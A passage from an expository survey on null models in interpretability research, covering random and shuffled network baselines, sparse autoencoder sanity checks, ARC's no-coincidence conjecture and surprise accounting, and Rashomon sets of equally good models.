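Random networks do well on these tests partly because they pass on structure in their input, but they also have structure of their own. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded which token each network predicted next. In a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the most frequently predicted token came up 58.5 times as often as in a baseline that chose uniformly from the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

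They trace this to two parts of the architecture. The functions inside each block treat positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the activations of all sequences in the same direction. The attention mechanism, which averages information across tokens, then strengthens the effect. The random weights determine the direction. In a version of GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights, one seed favoured token 23,062 at every sequence length tested, while another favoured token 20,694.

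Li and colleagues call the effect robust across architectures, but its size varies more than a hundredfold. The larger GPT-2 produced its most frequent output in up to 10.2% of the random sequences. A small network with the architecture of Meta's LLaMA-2 did so in only 0.06% to 0.09%, or six to nine times in 10,000 sequences. A statistical test showed that both networks' outputs depart from a uniform distribution.

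A researcher who finds that a trained GPT-2 strongly prefers one token might attribute the preference to the training data when it came from the random initial weights. Li and colleagues report that these early biases persist through training, strongly enough to distinguish two models that differ only in their seed. Comparing the model with one untrained network could also mislead her, because a network with a different seed would favour a different token. She would have to use many seeds and check whether each network strongly favours some token, even if the token differs between networks.

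### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers use a linear probe to look for a concept they already have in mind. To find concepts without naming them first, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of one layer. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

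A dictionary can have more than 100,000 latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers use language models instead. One model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. If the predictions are good, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score requires a trained transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and scored 100 latents from each. Besides the trained models, they used three random versions:

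- the original model as it was before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the network;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

They also included, as a control, a trained model that received a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control stayed close to chance. The control result suggests that a random network needs only to give a word the same vector each time it appears to score well. The sparse autoencoder can then find a latent for that word, and that latent is easy to describe.

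The latents themselves support this. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent in layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. In the untrained version, a latent in layer 12 responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches or running shoes. Heap and colleagues measured the difference with entropy, which is low if a latent responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still got good scores.

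The entropy measure therefore distinguished between models that the interpretability score could not separate. Heap and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders recover more from a trained transformer than from a random one, and object only to treating the average score as proof.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why random transformers suit sparse autoencoders so well. The first is that the text is already sparse, and random weights preserve this. If an activation x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the sum still has only a few terms. The second is that random layers make their input sparser. In small experiments, word vectors became easier to rewrite as short sums after passing through a random two-layer network. Heap and colleagues leave open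 which reason matters more.

Bricken and colleagues, however, reported in 2023 that the scores did separate trained from random transformers with a single layer. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low, but it narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. This fits the explanation about words, because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a single token, so a network can't get it without training.

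### Randomising the tool instead of the model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained transformer and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. Their main model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another they did the same to the encoder, which determines which latents are active. A third version let each dictionary direction change during training, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

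The headline figures look bad for sparse autoencoders because the restricted versions scored about as well as the normal one. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 at using latents to edit a fact without disturbing others.

Most of these near-ties come from the softer version, which is not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so training can determine 36% of its squared length, and the encoder trains unrestricted. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on several measures. They accounted for 58% and 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder and 79% for the softer version. On fact editing they scored between 0.57 and 0.63. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents got an interpretability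 score above 0.7.

The single-latent test is the exception. At one setting, a dictionary of random directions scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents (their dictionary for Gemma has 73,728), some will match a concept by chance. This is the hundred-properties problem on a much larger scale, and the random dictionary's score shows how much the search alone can produce.

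They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check the dictionary against those directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, though these autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation. The fourth type recovered 43%. Autoencoders can therefore reconstruct activations well with mostly wrong directions, which a comparison with a random transformer would not have revealed.

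### Shuffled weights

A network with new random weights differs from a trained one in many ways, and some of those differences are uninteresting. For example, training usually makes a few weights much larger than the rest. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their sizes and destroys only their arrangement.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) uses this comparison to ask whether networks divide into modules. A network is clusterable if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections within groups and weak connections between them. Trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, but this is weak evidence of modules because any unevenness in the weights can produce some clusters. The results against shuffled copies depend on the training method. Networks trained with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) or pruning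 (which removes weak connections) were often more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Large networks trained to classify photographs were reliably more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. The Monte Carlo formula gives a p-value of about 0.02 for both results (1/51 and 2/101, respectively).

An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used two kinds of shuffle to separate the effect of a network's pattern of connections from the effect of its weight values. Pruning sets many weights to zero, and an ordinary shuffle moves these zeros along with the other weights. The second kind rearranges only the non-zero weights, so it keeps the pattern of connections. These copies were more clusterable than the ordinary shuffles, which suggests that pruning had removed the right connections to create modules. The trained networks were more clusterable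 still, so the values of the remaining weights also mattered.

A circuit is a small set of components that supposedly carries out one task, and the natural comparison for it is a random set of components from the same network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts. The paper applies these tests to six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

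### When the verdict changes with the comparison

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an AI system to test 141 hypotheses about models trained on gene activity in single cells. One was that the models arrange genes in loops. Kendiukhov compared the real arrangement with ones made by shuffling the numbers that represent each gene. The real arrangement had significantly more loops in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 layers for two other datasets. Kendiukhov also rewired the network of nearest neighbours among genes, so that each gene kept the same number of neighbours but got different ones. None of the 24 tests against the rewired networks was significant.

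Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. The result seems to suggest the opposite, because the real network didn't have significantly more loops than the rewired ones, where genes have different neighbours. Random rewiring may also create many loops of its own, in which case we can learn little from the test. Neither comparison includes an untrained model, so we can't use them to determine whether training produced the loops.

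A study of brain activity shows the same dependence with better-controlled comparisons. Researchers can predict activity in the brain's language areas from the activations of a language model that reads the same text, and some take accurate predictions as a sign that the model processes language somewhat as people do. Activations from models trained on computer code also predict this brain activity fairly well. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2, five on simple English stories and 20 on code in four forms, from Python to machine code. Three more copies kept their random starting weights.

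The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity on four sets of brain data, with p-values corrected for the twelve comparisons in the study.

| Brain data | Random weights | Code | English | English minus random | English minus code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 | +0.057 (p = 0.145) | +0.053 (p < 0.001) |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 | +0.051 (p = 0.145) | +0.059 (p < 0.001) |
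| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 | +0.014 (p = 0.186) | +0.005 (p = 0.134) |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 | −0.004 (p = 1) | 0.000 (p = 1) |

On the first two datasets, the models trained on English clearly beat those trained on code. But no comparison with randomly weighted models is significant on any dataset after correction. Someone who read only the p-values might conclude that training on English is better than training on code but no better than leaving the weights random.

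The sizes of the differences rule out that reading. On Pereira-243, English is ahead of random weights and code by almost the same amount, 0.057 and 0.053 respectively. The lead over code is estimated more precisely, with a 95% interval of 0.046 to 0.060, compared with 0.022 to 0.092 for the lead over random weights.

The first interval is wider for two reasons. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.015 among the random networks, roughly three times that among the English models. There were also only three random networks, so their spread is poorly estimated, and the interval has to extend about 3.8 standard errors on each side, rather than the 2.2 used in the comparison with code. If Parra had used ten random networks and found the same gap and spread, the corrected p-value would have been far below 0.001.

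A rank test has the same limit. All five English models beat all three random ones on both datasets, which is the most one-sided result possible. But there are only 56 ways to choose which three of the eight networks are random, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/56, or 0.036, which would not stay below 0.05 after a correction for even two tests.

The small number of runs and high variance therefore explain why the differences on the first two datasets were not statistically significant. On Fedorenko2016, however, the English models scored slightly below the random ones, so more runs would probably not reveal much of an advantage.

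The shortage of random networks also weakens Parra's claim that training on code leaves scores near the level of random weights. On Pereira-243 the estimated gain from code is only 0.004, but the interval runs from −0.032 to 0.040, so the data don't exclude a gain most of the size of the one from English. Differences in repetition also complicate the comparison between English and code. Training made almost seven passes through the Python corpus, a little over one through the English corpus, and only about a third of a pass through the assembly code.

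The random networks still change how one should read the raw scores. On Tuckute2024, an untrained network scores 0.274, which is 84% of the 0.325 scored by an English-trained one. Without the untrained score for comparison, a score of 0.266 for a model trained on code would look like evidence that the model learned something about language from code.

### What beating a random network leaves open

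The researcher in the last section has a location probe that works on 5% of random weight settings and 98% of networks trained with her recipe. If she compared her trained network with 100 random ones, the probe would probably work better on hers than on nearly all of them. She could rightly report that training mattered, but almost every run of her recipe would give the same result.

The Monte Carlo test can't show her this, because it includes only one trained network. If her network beats all 100 null models, p is 0.0099 whether the property turns up in 98% of training runs or in 2%. The place coordinates in Pythia-160m are a real example. Its final layers score about 25 standard deviations above networks with random blocks, which is strong evidence that training the blocks helped. But another model trained on the same text might do as well or much better, and researchers would have to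 include other trained models in the comparison to find out.

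## Must a surprising property have an explanation inside the network?

When a probe works far better on a trained network than on 100 random ones, researchers usually assume that some mechanism is responsible and start looking for it. Mathematicians make a similar assumption about numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to turn this assumption into a precise conjecture about circuits, and hopes to extend it to neural networks.

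### Gowers's principle

Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, which means that each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody can prove this, or even rule out that every digit is 0 or 1 from some point on. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Mathematicians have calculated trillions of digits without finding any sign of bias.

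The first step relies on what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The reason doesn't have to be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

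The reason may also differ from the one people expect. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is not a whole number, though anyone who stopped after twelve decimal places would conclude that it was. It comes so close because it is the sum of a series that begins with two whole numbers, 640,320³ and 744, and the remaining terms are tiny.

The principle doesn't imply that every mathematical truth has a reason. On the website Edge, Freeman Dyson gave a possible example of one that doesn't, the claim that reversing the digits of a power of two never produces a power of five. If the digits are as patternless as they look, the expected number of matches among powers with more than 100 digits is around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The claim can therefore be true without any reason, because only a match would be a coincidence.

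Gowers has to explain what "unlikely" means for a statement that is either true or false. He takes five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, adds them to 1,000,000 and gives the sum a 7% chance of being prime, because about 7% of the numbers in that range are. The sum is fixed, but he treats his way of choosing it as one of many similar ways. If he had used the last five digits, the sum would have been even and the chance zero. This is the reference class problem again, and he partly deals with it by limiting his principle to *natural* statements, which, roughly, contain few arbitrary constants. The statement "A linear probe reads location from layer 6 of this network" contains an arbitrary constant for every weight in the network, about 160 million for Pythia-160m.

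Doron Zeilberger writes in *Opinion 90* that mathematicians take some things for granted that they can't prove, including that every coincidence has a reason. ARC wanted to state this belief precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.

### ARC's conjecture about circuits

A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits, passes it through simple gates and outputs another string. It is reversible if every gate can be undone, so that two different inputs never give the same output. ARC considers reversible circuits C that map 3n bits to 3n bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

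To see how unlikely this is, suppose that the circuit shuffles all 2^(3n) strings at random. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. Each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and so avoids doing so with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. If we treat the outputs as independent, the probability that all of them avoid it is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

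For n = 3, there are 64 such inputs and the probability is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. (The shortcut e⁻⁸ gives 0.0003, and an exact calculation, taking into account that a shuffle never repeats an output, gives 0.0001.) For n = 10, the probability is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit has it, because an input that ends in zeros then gives an output that ends in ones. ARC's thought is that every circuit with P must have some such structure, since luck is hopeless as an explanation. The conjecture is that a single fast program, the verifier, can recognise all these structures if it gets a hint. It receives the circuit and an advice string, and must meet two conditions:

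- if C has the property P, some advice string of reasonable length makes the verifier accept C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string does.

("Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.)

The verifier needs the room for mistakes that the second condition leaves. If a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n, only 2ⁿ different strings matter, so the chance of P rises to (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), or about 37%. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and it may have no way to tell them from the other 63%. An accepted advice string is therefore evidence that P might hold, not a proof. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a search problem has no solution,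 a short certificate can prove it. Most complexity theorists think this is false.

ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has P by luck. But someone might refute it, and ARC writes that a refutation could make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

### The distribution does the work

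ARC's first attempt used a simpler property. The circuits took n bits and returned one bit, and the supposed coincidence was that a circuit always output 1. If each of the 2ⁿ outputs were a coin toss, the probability of this would be 2^(−2ⁿ), about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

But under some of the most natural ways to generate random circuits, such as stacking many random layers, most circuits ignore their input and always give the same output, so they don't behave like coin tosses. If half of those circuits always output 1, the property has a probability near 1/2 and needs no explanation. This version was also too easy for the verifier, which could run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if the output was always 1.

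In the next version, circuits took 2n bits and returned n, and the property was that the output was never all zeros. Testing a few inputs no longer helps, because a circuit may produce all zeros so rarely that the tests miss it. The coin-toss estimate is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2^(2n)), the same as for P. But ARC dropped this version too, because the circuits could still collapse to a constant. A circuit whose output is one fixed random string avoids all zeros with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 99.9% for n = 10. Whether a property with this coin-toss estimate is an outrageous coincidence therefore depends on how the circuits are generated. Reversible circuits can't collapse to a constant, because each output occurs exactly once.

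Neural networks with random weights can fall on either side of this line, as Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, show. What matters is the activation function, the simple fixed function that each layer applies to its sums. They feed two different inputs into a very wide random network and follow the correlation between the resulting values from layer to layer. If the weights are scaled so that these values neither grow nor shrink, a correlation k in one layer becomes

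C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / S

in the next. The numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on describe the shape of the activation function, and S is its mean square. The first of them, a₀, is the average of the activation function over a standard bell curve. If a₀ is zero, then C(0) = 0, and the correlation shrinks towards zero as the layers go by. If a₀ is anything else, even unrelated inputs become correlated. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that random networks with a nonlinear activation function have nearly independent outputs exactly when this average is zero.

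The common activation function ReLU fails the test. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its average output is about 0.4. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.61 after one further layer, 0.68 after two and 0.74 after three, and eventually the two become almost indistinguishable. If we subtract the average from every ReLU output, the correlations are instead 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and they keep falling towards zero. The function tanh passes without any adjustment because its positive and negative halves cancel out. Li and colleagues traced the biases of untrained transformers partly to a similar asymmetry.

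Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new property for such networks, that no input from a chosen set gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. If the outputs are independent, the chance that a network has this property for m inputs is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^m, which becomes tiny as m grows. But if a deep ReLU network gives every input nearly the same output, the chance is close to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ however large m is. A researcher who assumed independence could find this property in an ordinary random ReLU network and look for a mechanism that doesn't exist.

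Their theorem relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with the depth. It covers only random weights, so it can supply a baseline for trained networks but doesn't describe them.

### Counting surprise in bits

The conjecture is only about whether an explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes scoring explanations by their total surprise, where a smaller total is better. The total is the number of bits the explanation takes plus the surprisal that the fact still has once we know the explanation.

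ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, which feed two halves of seven AND or OR gates each. Some connections have NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. The table gives the scores of four explanations, each adding to the one before.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
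|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. Noticing this takes one bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits of surprise. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, one for each pair of connections. This pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125 and reduces the surprise by barely more than the 15 bits used. The last step takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates, and removes all the remaining surprise, because it shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true.

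The first figure, 256 bits, assumes that each output is an independent fair coin toss. But circuits of this shape can't produce most of the 2²⁵⁶ possible output patterns. They have 15 gates that could be AND or OR and 30 places where a NOT gate could go, so there are at most 2⁴⁵ of them. In at least one in 2²³ of these circuits, the final gate is an OR and one half negates the other in this way, so the output is always TRUE. A constant TRUE therefore carries at most 23 bits of surprise when compared with random circuits of the same shape.

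ARC also proposes a way to tell when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that went into producing the fact, there is no reason to expect one. In the example, ARC filled in one half at random, copied its negation into the other half and joined the two with an OR, so there was nothing else to find unless, as ARC adds, the construction was accidentally redundant.

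De Morgan's laws let us move every NOT gate back to the inputs, swapping ANDs and ORs along the way, without changing what the circuit computes. Each half then has only eight places for a NOT gate and seven other gates, so the same explanation takes 8 + 7 + 1 = 16 bits. The score depends on how we write the circuit down, much as the surprisal of a run of coin tosses depends on how we describe it.

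Jacob Hilton of ARC argues that a coincidence calls for an explanation only if its probability is much lower than 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of bits used to pick the property. This rule replaces Gowers's judgment about which statements are natural with a count of bits. Picking one of 500 properties takes about 9 bits, so the property's probability would have to be much lower than 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. If each property has a 1% chance of holding, about five will hold by chance, and none of those needs an explanation.

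ARC's property P passes this test easily. For n = 20, ARC's suggested method for generating random circuits uses 400 layers of 20 gates. About 231,000 bits are enough to specify any such circuit, so there are at most about 2^231,000 of them. The estimated probability that one has P by chance is about 1 in 2^1,500,000, so chance should not produce even one circuit of that size with P.

Some findings about real networks also pass this test. Pythia-160m leads networks with random blocks by 25 standard deviations. If the scores of random networks followed a normal distribution that far out, which a sample of 100 can't confirm, that lead would amount to about 450 bits of surprise, far more than anyone uses to choose a property. By Gowers's principle, something about the trained blocks must explain the gap.

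### Low loss as the surprising fact

For ARC, the surprising fact about a trained network is its low loss on the training data. ARC's reference class is networks with random weights, which would do far worse than GPT-4. Low loss is not surprising compared with other runs of the same training recipe, because nearly every run achieves it.

The loss is low because developers trained the network to lower it, but that explains how the weights came about and leaves open how they work. ARC's small circuit is similar. It always outputs TRUE because somebody built it that way, but a person who knew nothing of its history could still find the two halves that negate each other.

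The harder question is how long the explanation has to be. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits of optimisation. Gradient descent adjusts every weight thousands of times, and nobody knows how to express the resulting optimisation in bits. If it puts several bits into each weight, an explanation that accounts for the whole loss could be about as long as the list of weights. Surprise accounting allows explanations this long. If a network has memorised a set of facts and no shorter explanation exists, ARC accepts a lookup table. ARC also doesn't require the explanation to be understandable to humans, as long as an algorithm can use it. So even if the no-coincidence principle holds for networks, it doesn't guarantee that an interpretability researcher will find a mechanism she recognises.

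David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), criticises its research agenda in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Part of the dispute concerns facts that a network simply absorbs from its data. For example, a chess network may value a queen at a certain number of pawns only because that figure works best on average. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* concedes that some weights may have no explanation except that training tuned them to match an average, and says that a good theory of explanation should be able to handle such cases.

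In an exchange on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one side wants to treat purely computational systems as a separate problem, so that a failure to explain one can't be blamed on the data. The other side replies that ARC doesn't plan to separate them, and would instead score each explanation by how much it matters to the network's behaviour and spend a fixed amount of compute on improving it. Treating them separately seems the better test of the principle, because otherwise almost any failure could be attributed to a regularity in the data.

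Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a neural network this way, it would still have a low loss. The original network and the random numbers used to scramble it would be a short explanation of that loss, but no one could find them by studying the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms. This would help with networks whose training ARC can observe, but relying on it means conceding that, for some networks, researchers may need the training history to find the explanation.

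### Matching sampling

No human can read an explanation as long as the network, so some test is needed to show that it explains anything. Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has judged explanations by whether they help predict the network's average output. The usual way to estimate that average is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, that for every network there is a short explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the average at least as accurately as sampling does, in about the same computing time.

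The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC admits it can't define formally. Roughly, the algorithm can't assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes n bits, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further information gives 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred results alone don't justify changing the estimate of 0 for the other inputs.

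ARC's first statement of the principle failed because the "explanation" could contain the answer. In the repaired version, the network has a second input, the context, and the algorithm has to estimate the average output for a random context. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe something more general. A stricter version requires that a second algorithm can find the explanation in about the time training takes.

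Another of ARC's examples shows which deviations need a reason. A circuit takes 100 bits and returns one, and a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin tosses, this gap would be more than 20 trillion standard deviations, so there must be some structure. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output. The circuit then has just 1,024 separate outputs, and an average of 0.49 is about 0.6 standard deviations from 0.5, which could easily happen by chance. The explanation has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but it doesn't have to say why the average is 0.01 too low. The algorithm can find that gap by running the circuit on the 1,024 cases.

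A chance deviation can need mentioning when it results from selection. If a training procedure tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average is unusually far off by chance, ARC holds that the explanation should include this fact, even though the estimating algorithm may be unable to check it.

The clearest success so far concerns random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They track the distribution's cumulants, which are its means, its variances and covariances, and a series of corrections for departures from a bell curve. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and a small enough error tolerance, their method beats sampling by a factor proportional to the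 network's width. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

These networks are untrained, so they have no learned structure to explain, and the method needs no advice. It provides a baseline calculated from a network's own weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* applies Gowers's principle to that baseline. If a network's behaviour is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, the network must have some structure that the estimate has missed.

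Trained networks are harder because the corrections that the method drops may no longer be small. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View*, which gives its author's views and not ARC's, says that ARC does not yet fully understand how to identify structure and use it to correct the estimate in even one non-trivial case. It adds that continued failure to find such a case would be "a huge red flag".

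## What counts as a model that training could have produced?

ARC compares trained networks with random ones, and most null models in interpretability studies are also random networks. To find out whether a property is typical of training, a researcher has to compare her model with other *trained* models and decide which ones count.

On the strictest reading there are none, since a fixed recipe and seed allow only one result, so she has to let something vary.

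### The outcome distribution as a formula

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, vary only the random choices within a run. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which means gradient descent on random batches.) They train networks to sort inputs into two classes. The probability that an optimiser OPT, given the training set S, produces the function f is

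P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ I(M(θ_f) = f) × P_OPT(θ_f | θ_i, S) × P_par(θ_i) dθ_i dθ_f

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is a list of the labels that a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs. With 100 test images, f is a string of 100 zeros and ones.
- θ_i and θ_f are the initial and final weights.
- P_par(θ_i) is the initialisation distribution.
- P_OPT(θ_f | θ_i, S) is the probability that the optimiser, starting from θ_i, stops at θ_f. It stops after the first pass through the data that leaves no training example misclassified.
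- M turns a set of weights into the function they compute, and I is 1 if that function is f and 0 if it isn't.

The integral adds this up over all possible initial and final weights. Suppose 60% of initial weights always lead to f, another 30% lead to it under half of the possible batch orders, and the rest never do. Then P_OPT(f|S) is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75. Nobody can calculate the integral for a real network, so Mingard and colleagues train between 10,000 and a million networks and count how often each f appears, in order to compare these frequencies with the ones that random sampling of weights would give.

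Because f records only behaviour on the test inputs, two networks that work differently inside can count as the same outcome. An interpretability researcher can avoid this by replacing the condition M(θ_f) = f with "θ_f has the property". She also has to keep the stopping rule fixed. In some experiments, Mingard and colleagues continue training after the network has stopped making errors, and a property that develops late might appear only in those runs.

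### From other seeds to every network with the same loss

In this invented example, a researcher finds that her language model has a neuron that is active only inside quotation marks. The table uses made-up percentages to show how common such a neuron might be among different sets of alternatives.

| Alternatives | What varies | Models with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds | Initial weights and the random order of the data | 90% |
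| Other settings | Also the learning rate, the batch size and any planned order, such as easy texts first | 70% |
| Other data | Also the training text | 40% |
| Other architectures and optimisers | Also the network's layout and the rule for changing its weights | 15% |
| Every network with equally low loss | All of the above, whether or not training would ever find the network | No figure without a measure |
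| Released models | Seeds only, but counting only the runs that the developer kept | 97% |

The recipe determines how to sample other seeds, but not how to sample learning rates or collections of text, so the researcher has to choose a mix and state it. If half of her alternative collections were legal contracts, which contain hardly any dialogue, the neuron's frequency might drop from 40% to 20%. A wider class can also raise the frequency. If her own training text had contained few quotation marks, the neuron might have been rare under her recipe but common under others.

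Networks with equally low loss make up what machine learning researchers call a Rashomon set. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. As *Can we Agree?* (2023) recounts, the statistician Leo Breiman brought the idea into statistics and machine learning in 2001, to describe different models that predict about equally well but for different reasons. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set by a loss threshold, which we can write as

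R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the class of models under consideration, L is the training loss, f* is a reference model (usually the one with the lowest loss), and ε is the tolerance. If the best model has a loss of 2.50 and ε is 0.01, the set R contains every model in F with a loss of 2.51 or less. R depends on F, as *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes, so "every network with equally low loss" refers only to networks in F.

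When F is finite, the researcher can count models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) defines the Rashomon ratio as the number of models in R divided by the number in F. If F has a million models, of which 2,000 are in R, the ratio is 0.2%, and if 500 of those 2,000 have some property, its frequency in R is 25%. But a network's weights can vary continuously, so the possible models can't be counted. The researcher has to choose a measure instead, as people do when they pick a chord at random.

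She can avoid that choice by training many networks and keeping those whose loss is low enough. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result the *empirical* Rashomon set, because it contains only the models that the chosen training procedures reached. Even if all of these models share a property, many low-loss networks that those procedures never reach may lack it.

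### Shared starting points and early accidents

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on new examples. In the formula, P_par then puts all its probability on one set of weights, the shared checkpoint. Only the order of the examples and the initial values of any weights the developer adds are still random.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one checkpoint 20 times and finds a property in all 20 copies. She has good evidence that this fine-tuning produces the property in this checkpoint. But all 20 copies inherited the same chance effects of the original training, so they count as only one sample for a claim about language models in general.

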